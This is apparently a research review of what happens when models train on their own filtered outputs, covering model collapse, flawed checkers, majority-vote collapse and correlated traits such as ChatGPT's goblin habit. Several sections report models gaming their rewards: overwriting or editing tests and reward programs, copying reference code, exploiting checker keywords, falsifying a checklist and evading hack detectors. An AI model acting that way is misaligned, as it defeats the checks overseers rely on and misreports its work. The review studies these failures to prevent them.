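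Language models can show this pattern without further training. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to estimate how often the coin would land heads. They used the answer to simulate the next ten flips and repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, but most of the final estimates were close to 0% or 100%. Experiments with people have produced a similar pattern.

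A model can change over several rounds through random drift, so change alone doesn't show that the filter caused it. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses work by Reali and Griffiths that derives the mathematics of drift from a chain of Bayesian learners, and treats such a process as a baseline for language change. The corresponding baseline for a training loop is a run with the same sampling and training but a filter that selects outputs at random.

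### Adding a filter to the chain

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models and divides each round into three phases. In the imitation phase, a model learns from its predecessor's outputs. In the interaction phase, it applies what it has learned to a task, and feedback rules out hypotheses that fail. In the transmission phase, it writes data for the next model. Checking or ranking outputs, as RAFT and ReST do, is part of the interaction phase.

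Under certain assumptions, the chain of training rounds provably converges on a single hypothesis whose prior probability is at least a local maximum among those the filter allows. If a filter accepted brief and wordy solutions equally often and the model slightly preferred wordy ones, all solutions would end up wordy. A trait could therefore spread even if solutions with it were no more likely to pass the filter.

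The proof assumes that each model settles on its most probable hypothesis before writing, the same assumption that produced 95% in the two-language example. Ren and colleagues argue that models learning from examples in a prompt behave approximately this way, but acknowledge that their assumptions don't hold exactly for all systems. Griffiths and Kalish also don't claim complete convergence, since 5% of the learners in their example still speak B.

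In the first experiment, each model received examples showing which objects switched on a light, wrote a rule, and used it to generate examples for the next copy of the model. Each of the five objects could be "on," "off" or "undetermined," giving 243 possible rules. Over successive rounds, the models' probabilities concentrated on very few rules, faster at low temperatures. Ren and colleagues also introduced a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave weak evidence, the probability of the "off" setting approached 100% in five of six versions of the prompt, and stronger evidence slowed this rise.

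They then added a check on each rule. With an older version of GPT-3.5 and no check, the final rules explained 4.8 of the eight starting examples on average, and 70% of runs ended with the screen "off." When an outside program checked the rules, the average rose to 7.7, and 80% of runs ended with the screen "off." The program could not correct the planted bias, because rules with and without it explained the examples equally well. (In this test the biased rule was the intended one, so its spread counted as a success.)

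In a second experiment, models extended a list of acronyms. Acronyms that spelled common words became more frequent whatever the starting mix. When 4 of the 20 starting examples spelled common words, the share that did so reached 94% without a filter. With a filter that passed only uncommon words, that share averaged 25%, although the results varied widely between runs.

In the last experiment, Ren and colleagues changed the model's weights. They trained Llama 2 7B with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse one. In each round, the model wrote several answers and a judge model ranked them by helpfulness. The answers became much longer than those of a model trained once with ordinary human feedback. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers limited the growth while keeping the answers helpful, but too strong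 a preference for brevity made them less helpful.

This fits the theory, but ordinary selection explains it equally well. A judge that ranked long answers higher would make them spread even if the model had no preference for them. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with random rankings.

### Ten rounds with and without a useful filter

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, included a random filter in their experiments. They ran ten rounds of a restarted loop with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, starting from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages and the original model trained on them under one of three conditions:

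- No filter.
- A random 70% of the passages.
- The best 70%, according to a larger model that tested whether a passage could answer questions, was consistent and could be summarized accurately.

The main measure was compositional structure, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same grammar. The score is the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in sentence structure across many pairs of sentences.

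| LLaMA-2-7B | Start | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Only the best-70% filter sustained compositional structure. Since the random filter removed just as many passages, the benefit must have come from which passages the filter kept. Mistral gave similar results, ending at 0.47 with the best-70% filter. Results were also similar with a judge from a different family of models, which makes it less likely that the original judge was favouring text like its own.

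The score in the unfiltered loop rose and then fell, which doesn't fit the steady amplification that Ren and colleagues predicted. Guo and colleagues suggest that training first makes language more regular, which raises the score, but that regularity alone can't preserve the distinctions communication needs. They repeated the test with artificially regular starting text, so that removing irregularities couldn't explain the early rise. The score went from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. Two very different starting texts ended at nearly the same score, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem would predict.

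Without a filter, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7%, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third round. The best-70% filter reduced this decline to 15.3% but did not stop it, presumably because a passage containing "wringed" can still be used to answer questions. Guo and colleagues note that judging passages by other tasks might preserve other features.

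With a sampling temperature of 1.0, the unfiltered score peaked in round 4 and ended at 0.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 moved the peak to round 2, and the score ended at 0.24. Using only 5,000 passages per round also made the score peak earlier.

### Model collapse and the effect of keeping old data

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for several kinds of deterioration in models that train repeatedly on generated data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including rising error, shrinking variety, the loss of rare data and the appearance of things that never occurred in the real data. In one well-known example of drift without a filter, each round fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The curve narrows until it has almost no width, but its error grows without limit because its average wanders away at random.

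Most early studies replaced the old data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each round's outputs to all the earlier data, including the original. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When new data replaced old, error rose each round, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the data accumulated, error stayed level or fell. The larger training set doesn't fully explain this, because replacing the originals with an equally large set of generated stories still made the models worse, though more slowly.

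They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. When data are replaced, every round adds the same amount to the error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When data accumulate, round $i$ adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, and the sum

$$1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \frac1{16} + \dots$$

never exceeds 1.65. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the reassuring result to a broader class of models, even as real data become a vanishing share of the total. It also constructs cases outside its assumptions in which accumulating data doesn't prevent rapid collapse.

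A model can lose information even when its error stays bounded. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences between faces but lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with bounded error, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

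Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all their real data, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Losses were also uneven in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), where training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated generated data strengthened skills that were already strong and weakened others.

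These results apply only partly to filtered fine-tuning, because a filter adds information that the model's outputs lack, such as which answers are correct, and the original model has already learned from a lot of human text. But restarting from that model each round isn't enough to prevent deterioration, since Guo and colleagues' unfiltered loop did this and still deteriorated.

Keeping old data also slows the spread of a trait that the filter favours. Suppose the developers in the praise example start with a batch of the original model's unfiltered answers. Each round, they add an equally large batch of filtered answers and train an ideal learner on the whole collection. After 20 rounds, 15.6% of answers would contain praise, compared with 81% if each round used only the newest filtered answers. The share would keep rising, but increasingly slowly, because each new batch makes up a smaller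 part of the collection.

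## Traits that spread because the filter makes mistakes

An unintended trait can also spread because the filter passes some outputs that fail at the intended task. If a model can produce these false positives reliably, training makes them more common, and the model scores well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker keeps any solution with the right final answer, including one reached by luck. Lucky guesses are more common when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions, gets all of those right, and guesses on the rest. If the answers are arbitrary numbers, almost every kept solution is sound. With five choices, the model guesses right on another 14% of questions, so 14 of every 44 kept solutions (32%) are unsound. With yes/no questions, the figure is 35 of 65, or 54%.

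Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem with STaR. Guessing at random gets about 20% of CommonsenseQA's five-way questions right, and using simple word associations gets about 30%. Some of the explanations STaR kept merely restated the question: the answer must have a certain property, this option has it, so this option is correct. Zelikman and colleagues expected yes/no questions to produce many poor explanations, and they left open how to filter out bad reasoning.

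Sampling more varied outputs can make the problem worse. Sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 instead of giving hints led to more right answers from wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written working degenerated into nonsense. Hints have a similar weakness. A model that has seen the answer can state it after any reasoning, so the answer check tests almost nothing. This probably explains the false positives that led Singh and colleagues to drop rationalization.

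Filtering still favours sound reasoning. In the five-choice example, it cuts the share of solutions with unsound reasoning from 70% of samples to 32% of those kept. But if the questions never change, that share stays at 32% in later rounds for an ideal learner.

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) tested a stricter filter in a continued loop. The filter recomputed the arithmetic in each solution, looked for values that contradicted earlier ones, and rejected impossible quantities such as negative numbers of people. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem in every round.

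| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Most common answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Right answer and checked steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The step checks rejected about 34% of the solutions with right answers. Some of these were probably sound, though Zhang calls them lucky guesses. For example, the checks flag a named quantity that changes by more than half over several steps, which can happen in a correct solution. With only the answer check, the share of right-answer solutions that would also have passed the step checks stayed flat or fell slightly, so flawed reasoning persisted but did not take over.

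### How a rare exploit takes over

An exploit that always passes is more dangerous than a lucky guess, especially on hard problems. Suppose honest attempts at some programming problems pass the tests 2% of the time, and in one attempt in 1,000 the model overwrites the tests so that they always pass. Out of 10,000 attempts, the filter keeps about 200 honest solutions and all 10 exploits. The exploit's share rises from 0.1% to 4.8% in one round because an exploit is 50 times as likely to pass as an honest attempt.

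| Round | Exploit's share, honest attempts pass 2% | Exploit's share, honest attempts pass 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.20% |

The table assumes an ideal learner and new problems every round, so honest attempts keep passing at the same rate. The exploit needs no skill at the problems, so it works on new ones immediately. Even if the honest pass rate doubled every round, the exploit would reach 94% by round three.

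Capping the number of solutions kept per problem increases the exploit's share of the pooled data. With 32 samples per problem and equal numbers of both kinds of problem, that share after one round of filtering is 0.24% without a cap and 0.42% with a cap of ten.

An experiment with online reinforcement learning followed a similar course. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, where the model's code could redefine the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. It began exploiting the loophole regularly after 80 to 100 training steps. By step 200, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only the tests it had rewritten, and another 14% solved the problem but also rewrote the tests.

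*Kevin* (2025) reports the same thing without a planted loophole. It also used online reinforcement learning, to train a model that writes fast code for graphics processors. An early 7-billion-parameter model often copied the slow reference program it was meant to replace. The paper suggests that on problems beyond the model's ability, the copies were probably the only outputs that earned any reward. A stronger starting model helped, but it sometimes optimized only the trivial parts of a program. The training then gave zero reward to any answer that called the reference library's functions.

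### Which mistakes the model can exploit

A filter that errs at random does much less damage. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong outputs that it keeps and $\rho^-$ the share of right outputs that it discards. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right output by

$$\frac{1-\rho^-}{\rho^+}$$

This is above 1 whenever $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is positive. Even a filter that misjudges 40% of both kinds multiplies the odds by 1.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly in online reinforcement learning, and reports the same threshold there. In one of the studies, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. However, a Llama model in the same study collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

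Systematic errors are different because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with online reinforcement learning and planted errors in the checker. With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%. When the keyword was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models that learned to say "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic, while those that learned "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output. The damage depended on the way of answering that came with the keyword, rather than on how often the checker was wrong at first.

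False negatives can spread traits as well. In another of their experiments, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Many real filters make exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi find that programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, whereas test suites and judge models more often accept wrong ones. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a widely used collection of software bugs, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests. Some judge models approved an answer that was only a colon.

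A flawed test suite doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained small programming models with GRPO on 250 tasks, basing rewards on either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra ones. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the 2,821 suspected false positives were definitely wrong programs. Yet the share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps, and the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points in their success on new tasks.

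A likely reason is that the wrong programs had little in common. In the largest group, all 55 were different, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong output. Learning a wrong program that passes one task's tests doesn't help a model pass another's, whereas overwriting the tests works on every task. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' multiplication network, a wrong answer survived much better when the checker accepted it on every problem. Chuyifei Zhang warns that larger models or longer training could give different results.

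### Expert iteration on deliberately flawed rewards

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether exploits learned on some tasks carry over to others. In the first, researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks with flawed rewards. Four sets, used for training, rewarded exploits such as agreeing with a user's false belief. The other four, used for testing, rewarded different exploits, such as choosing code that merely listed the expected test results. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five responses to each training prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, each with 100 examples from every training set, it exploited the flaws in the test tasks 2.6 times as often as before. The increase ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points across the test sets. Its private reasoning, which did not affect the reward, also more often mentioned how its answers would be graded.

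The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, without the loop, imitate high-scoring answers that GPT-4 had written under instructions to seek approval. Its rate of exploits on held-out datasets rose to between 1.3 and 2.0 times that of the best comparison model, whether the examples were used for fine-tuning or placed in the prompt.

In the second experiment, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used five tasks. They progressed from flattery to falsifying a checklist, and then to a final task, used only for testing, in which a model could edit the program that calculated its reward. GPT-4o-mini was trained in a continued loop, with one round per training task. One version made a single attempt at each prompt. The other could make up to five, seeing its reward and reflecting on it between attempts. Both had the same budget of generated text.

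With single attempts, two of three training runs stopped early because they produced fewer than ten successful exploits to train on, and no model edited its reward. With reflection, models edited their reward in two of three training runs, though very rarely. The extra variation came from reflection itself. Without training, GPT-4o-mini falsified the checklist against instructions in 2% of its reflective runs, but never in 10,000 single attempts.

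These experiments show that exploits can be inherited and generalize, but not how well they would compete with honest work, because McKee-Reid and colleagues kept only successful exploits and the first experiment trained only on prompts where exploiting the flaw scored highest. The models are also old by current standards.

### How far learned reward hacking generalizes

Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from online reinforcement learning. The model that overwrote its tests did so on new problems, but they all had the same loophole. Chuyifei Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to hack became misaligned more broadly. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, so training on them would be less likely to teach a model that it is the kind that cheats.

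Filtered data can pass reward hacking on to later training. In their review, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Of eight models without the fine-tuning, two learned to hack, but the real performance of those two stopped improving rather than collapsing. Selecting the fine-tuning data by true success instead of the flawed reward removed the inherited hacking. Results may differ for other model families, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

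### Majority votes and self-judging

Some filters, such as a majority vote among the model's own answers, change as the model does. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this vote as the reward in online reinforcement learning, with 32 answers to each mathematics problem. At first, a 7-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On a hard set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement among its answers rose sharply. It had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

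*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. All its samples agreed, so it got full reward.

The replicator equation doesn't predict this collapse when applied to each problem separately, because the problems share a model's weights. The model can learn to answer 0 to every problem, and that answer can win every vote. It is most likely to win on hard problems, where the answers are scattered. If the right answer gets 5% of the samples and every other answer gets less, a stock answer wins with only 6%. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably.

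Over five rounds of Xinyu Zhang's loop, filtering by majority vote did almost as well as filtering by checking the answers. The model was already right about 80% of the time, and five rounds may have been too few for a collapse. A collapse may also damage only some abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models whose performance in mathematics collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, while rewarding a model's confidence instead damaged those abilities too.

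*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that when the same weights write and grade the answers, training can also increase the reward by making the grader more lenient. Even without training, scores can be inflated. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges picked the best of 16 programs without seeing a correct solution. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, it overrated the ones it picked by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making a judge commit to its own solution before grading helped only if it could solve the problem.

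### Shifting preferences and sabotage

When users choose the outputs, their tastes may change with what the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend Ferbach and colleagues' analysis to this case. They represent preferences as a vector $w_t$ that moves toward the average features $\bar\varphi$ of the new model's outputs:

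$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The number $\beta$ sets how fast users' tastes change. Suppose users like pictures of cats and airplanes equally, but 60% of a model's pictures show airplanes. When tastes can shift, users come to prefer airplanes slightly, choose them more often, and so see even more of them. The share of airplanes would stay at 60% if tastes were fixed. Wei and colleagues prove that any type of output can take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and users' tastes.

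They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who initially liked only airplanes. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started out liking cats, cats took over instead. This is only weak evidence about shifting tastes, because $\beta$ was 0.01 and Ferbach and colleagues found much the same takeover with a fixed reward.

Some users might also choose bad outputs on purpose, perhaps on behalf of a competitor. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a fraction $\phi$ of users follow a hostile reward $\tilde r$ instead of the genuine reward $r$. With many candidates per choice, the update is

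$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

Suppose there are two kinds of output, good and bad. Genuine users weight good ones three times as heavily as bad ones, and saboteurs do the reverse. If saboteurs make up less than a quarter of users, good outputs take over completely. With 30% saboteurs, good outputs settle at 90% of the total, and with 40%, at 70%. Bad outputs persist in these two cases because the rarer they are, the more of the saboteurs' choices each one attracts.

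Wei and Zhang show that the model still improves by the genuine users' standards if the covariance between the two rewards is positive. If the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, even when real data is added.

### Remedies and their costs

The study that built the test-overwriting loophole also compared ways to stop the behaviour without removing the loophole. It used three detectors: a perfect one, a probe of the model's internal activity, and a judge model. Flagged answers were either discarded or penalized.

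| Detector | Discard flagged answers | Penalize flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.9% hacking | About 0% |
| Probe | Hacking broke out in one run | 0% |
| Judge model | Hacking broke out in two of three runs | Protected against hacking |

Penalties worked better than discarding, but filtered fine-tuning can only discard. With discarding, the training data still included correct solutions that also rewrote the tests. These answers were correctly labelled, so the habit of rewriting tests grew slowly even with the perfect detector. The judge was right about hacks only about half the time during training, and its false alarms made the model learn less programming with either method. In runs where hacking became widespread, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points, and some outputs looked like attempts to evade them.

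The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, in the hope that it won't exploit flaws when that instruction is absent. Hacking ranged from rare to almost constant, and the most protective prompt hurt programming performance the most.

Repairing the filter before training can be cheaper. Chuyifei Zhang's check draws 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and runs extra tests on them. It predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, fixing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those false positives. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. A more accurate checker doesn't always help much. Adding a judge model to a rule-based checker raised accuracy by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

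For majority voting, Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early, using known answers to 1% of the problems to detect when performance peaks. They also had the original model produce the labels once, before training. This prevented the collapse in their runs and did about as well as updating the labels, though the original model's mistakes stay in the labels. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, obtaining true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they picked them at random. For self-grading, *Soft-SVeRL* adds labelled examples to keep the grader accurate and penalizes it for approving too much.

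Real data can counteract shifting tastes, but it adds cost. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rare image classes to stay above 8% of outputs. When real images made up half of the training data and were spread evenly across the classes, the mix cost 41,000 units and missed the target. Raising the real share to 80% met the target but cost 65,600 units. A mix weighted toward the rare classes met it for about 44,000 units with only a third of the data real, but the developers had to decide in advance which classes to protect.

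Occasional use of a correct checker only partly offsets the errors of a flawed one. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, using a correct checker at every tenth step let a model that would otherwise have stalled eventually learn the task. Preventing collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept writing the keyword that fooled the flawed checker.

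## Traits that spread alongside what the filter rewards

An unintended trait can spread even if the filter never makes a mistake, because fine-tuning copies whole outputs and the filter scores only part of each one. Biologists call this a correlated response to selection. Breeders who chose dairy cows for milk yield ended up with less fertile cows, partly because some genes affect both traits.

The size of the effect follows from the covariance formula. Suppose an answer's chance of passing depends only on how playful it is, $x$, and rises in a straight line with it. With an ideal learner, the average of any other trait $z$ then changes by

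$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\,\Delta\bar x$$

The fraction is the slope of $z$ against $x$ among the model's samples. Suppose 20% of answers are playful, and 5% of playful answers and 0.5% of the others mention a goblin. The grader keeps 80% of the playful answers and 40% of the rest, which raises the playful share from 20% to 33.3%. The slope is 0.045, so the share of answers that mention a goblin rises from 1.4% to 2.0%.

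This growth stops once every answer is playful. At that point 5% of answers mention a goblin, and more filtering doesn't raise the figure because the grader scores playful answers the same with or without goblins. If the grader also gives slightly higher scores to goblins among equally playful answers, the share can keep rising past 5%. A developer who finds a correlated trait therefore needs to know whether the filter rewards that trait directly or only rewards something it occurs with.

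The correlation can also arise by accident from how developers assemble their data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models also learn incidental links, for instance between formatting and content. Some models rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format. The outputs kept in a round of filtering are another such dataset, with its own accidental patterns.

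Sometimes the accompanying trait matters more than the intended one. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. The experiment used no filter, but a grader that favoured warmth could plausibly push a model the same way.

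### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI traced this correlated trait through several of its models.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI looked again.

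"Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world.

The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making the habit stronger. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

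OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the use of creature words rose with the prompt, it also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increase without the prompt must have been much smaller, since creature words were much rarer there, but most of ChatGPT's responses are generated without the prompt.

The habit then got into the data for later training. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some rewarded outputs contain the tic, the model produces the tic more often, and developers fine-tune on outputs that contain it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words even more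 than GPT-5.4 had.

### What the reuse of outputs added

OpenAI gives no figure for how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused outputs, and there are other possible sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) rules out inheritance through the weights, because GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. It also lists GPT-5.4 among the models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-5.5, which is consistent with the habit coming from reused outputs.

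However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. Its training data also included web pages and some users' conversations with ChatGPT, and either could have contained earlier models' mentions of goblins. Separating these sources would require training otherwise identical models with and without the reused outputs, and with and without the reward, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. The goblin habit is good evidence that a small reward can change a model's vocabulary well outside the setting where the reward applies, but much weaker evidence that the habit grew because models trained on their predecessors' outputs.

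The 76.2% from the audit of the reward is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The audit also can't show whether the reward favoured goblins or only the style around them, because outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways. One test would be to replace each goblin in those outputs with a plainer word and score both versions.

Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps. Wu, Li and colleagues reviewed the evidence on verbal tics up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models. They consider training on human preferences a plausible but unproven cause of overused words in general. Services also change while people are measuring them. For example, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less.

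OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and creature words became less common in that model's responses. This took away the prompt that led to most of the mentions of goblins, but it didn't change what the model had learned. For future training, OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the data.

Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblins back. The company has given no figures for a model trained after both fixes. Filtering by word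 should work fairly well for a habit of using particular words, but it would leave any other tics that the same reward had encouraged.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers can spread because they are better, because graders overrate them, or both. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the overrating partly to the people who compare answers for training data. They find complex answers hard to judge and tend to rate longer ones higher. A reward model learns this pattern from their ratings, and a language model trained on the reward learns to pad its answers with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Process reward models, which grade each step of a solution separately, also have a strong length bias.

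Formatting may spread faster than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured verbose responses 60.1% of the time and structured ones 89.5% of the time. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, or at least what people like. But across all the biases studied, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in over 50% of cases for vague or jargon-filled responses.

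These percentages allow a rough estimate of what such a judge would do in a loop. Suppose each round keeps the better of two samples, and the judge prefers a response with the trait to one without it with probability $p$. An ideal learner's share of responses with the trait then follows

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + s_t(1-s_t)(2p-1)$$

If 10% of responses are verbose at the start, 22% are verbose after five rounds, while structured responses grow from 10% to 82% over the same period. Both estimates assume that the judge's preference stays the same as the model changes. They suggest that developers who correct their judges only for length could still get a model that puts most of its responses in lists.

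Corrections for length can work, as in Ren and colleagues' loop, and a program can easily check the result by counting words. Correcting for a trait the filter can't detect is much harder.

### Reasoning that the filter never checks

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An answer checker doesn't assess this reasoning, but fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce it along with the answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether the reasoning could pass on a tendency to cheat when none of the answers cheated.

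They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with the tests its program had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially, which counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
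2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, discarded the hacks and kept one of the remaining solutions.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the kept solutions with the system prompt removed.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. As a control, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on the same honest solutions but kept the system prompt that had produced them, and hacking fell. The increase therefore depended on replacing that prompt with a neutral one, which the researchers call recontextualization.

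The training set had only 146 examples, so the researchers could check many of them by hand. A judge model had labelled the hacks, and the researchers found and removed two or three that it had missed. They had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and they needed no judge to spot a hack.

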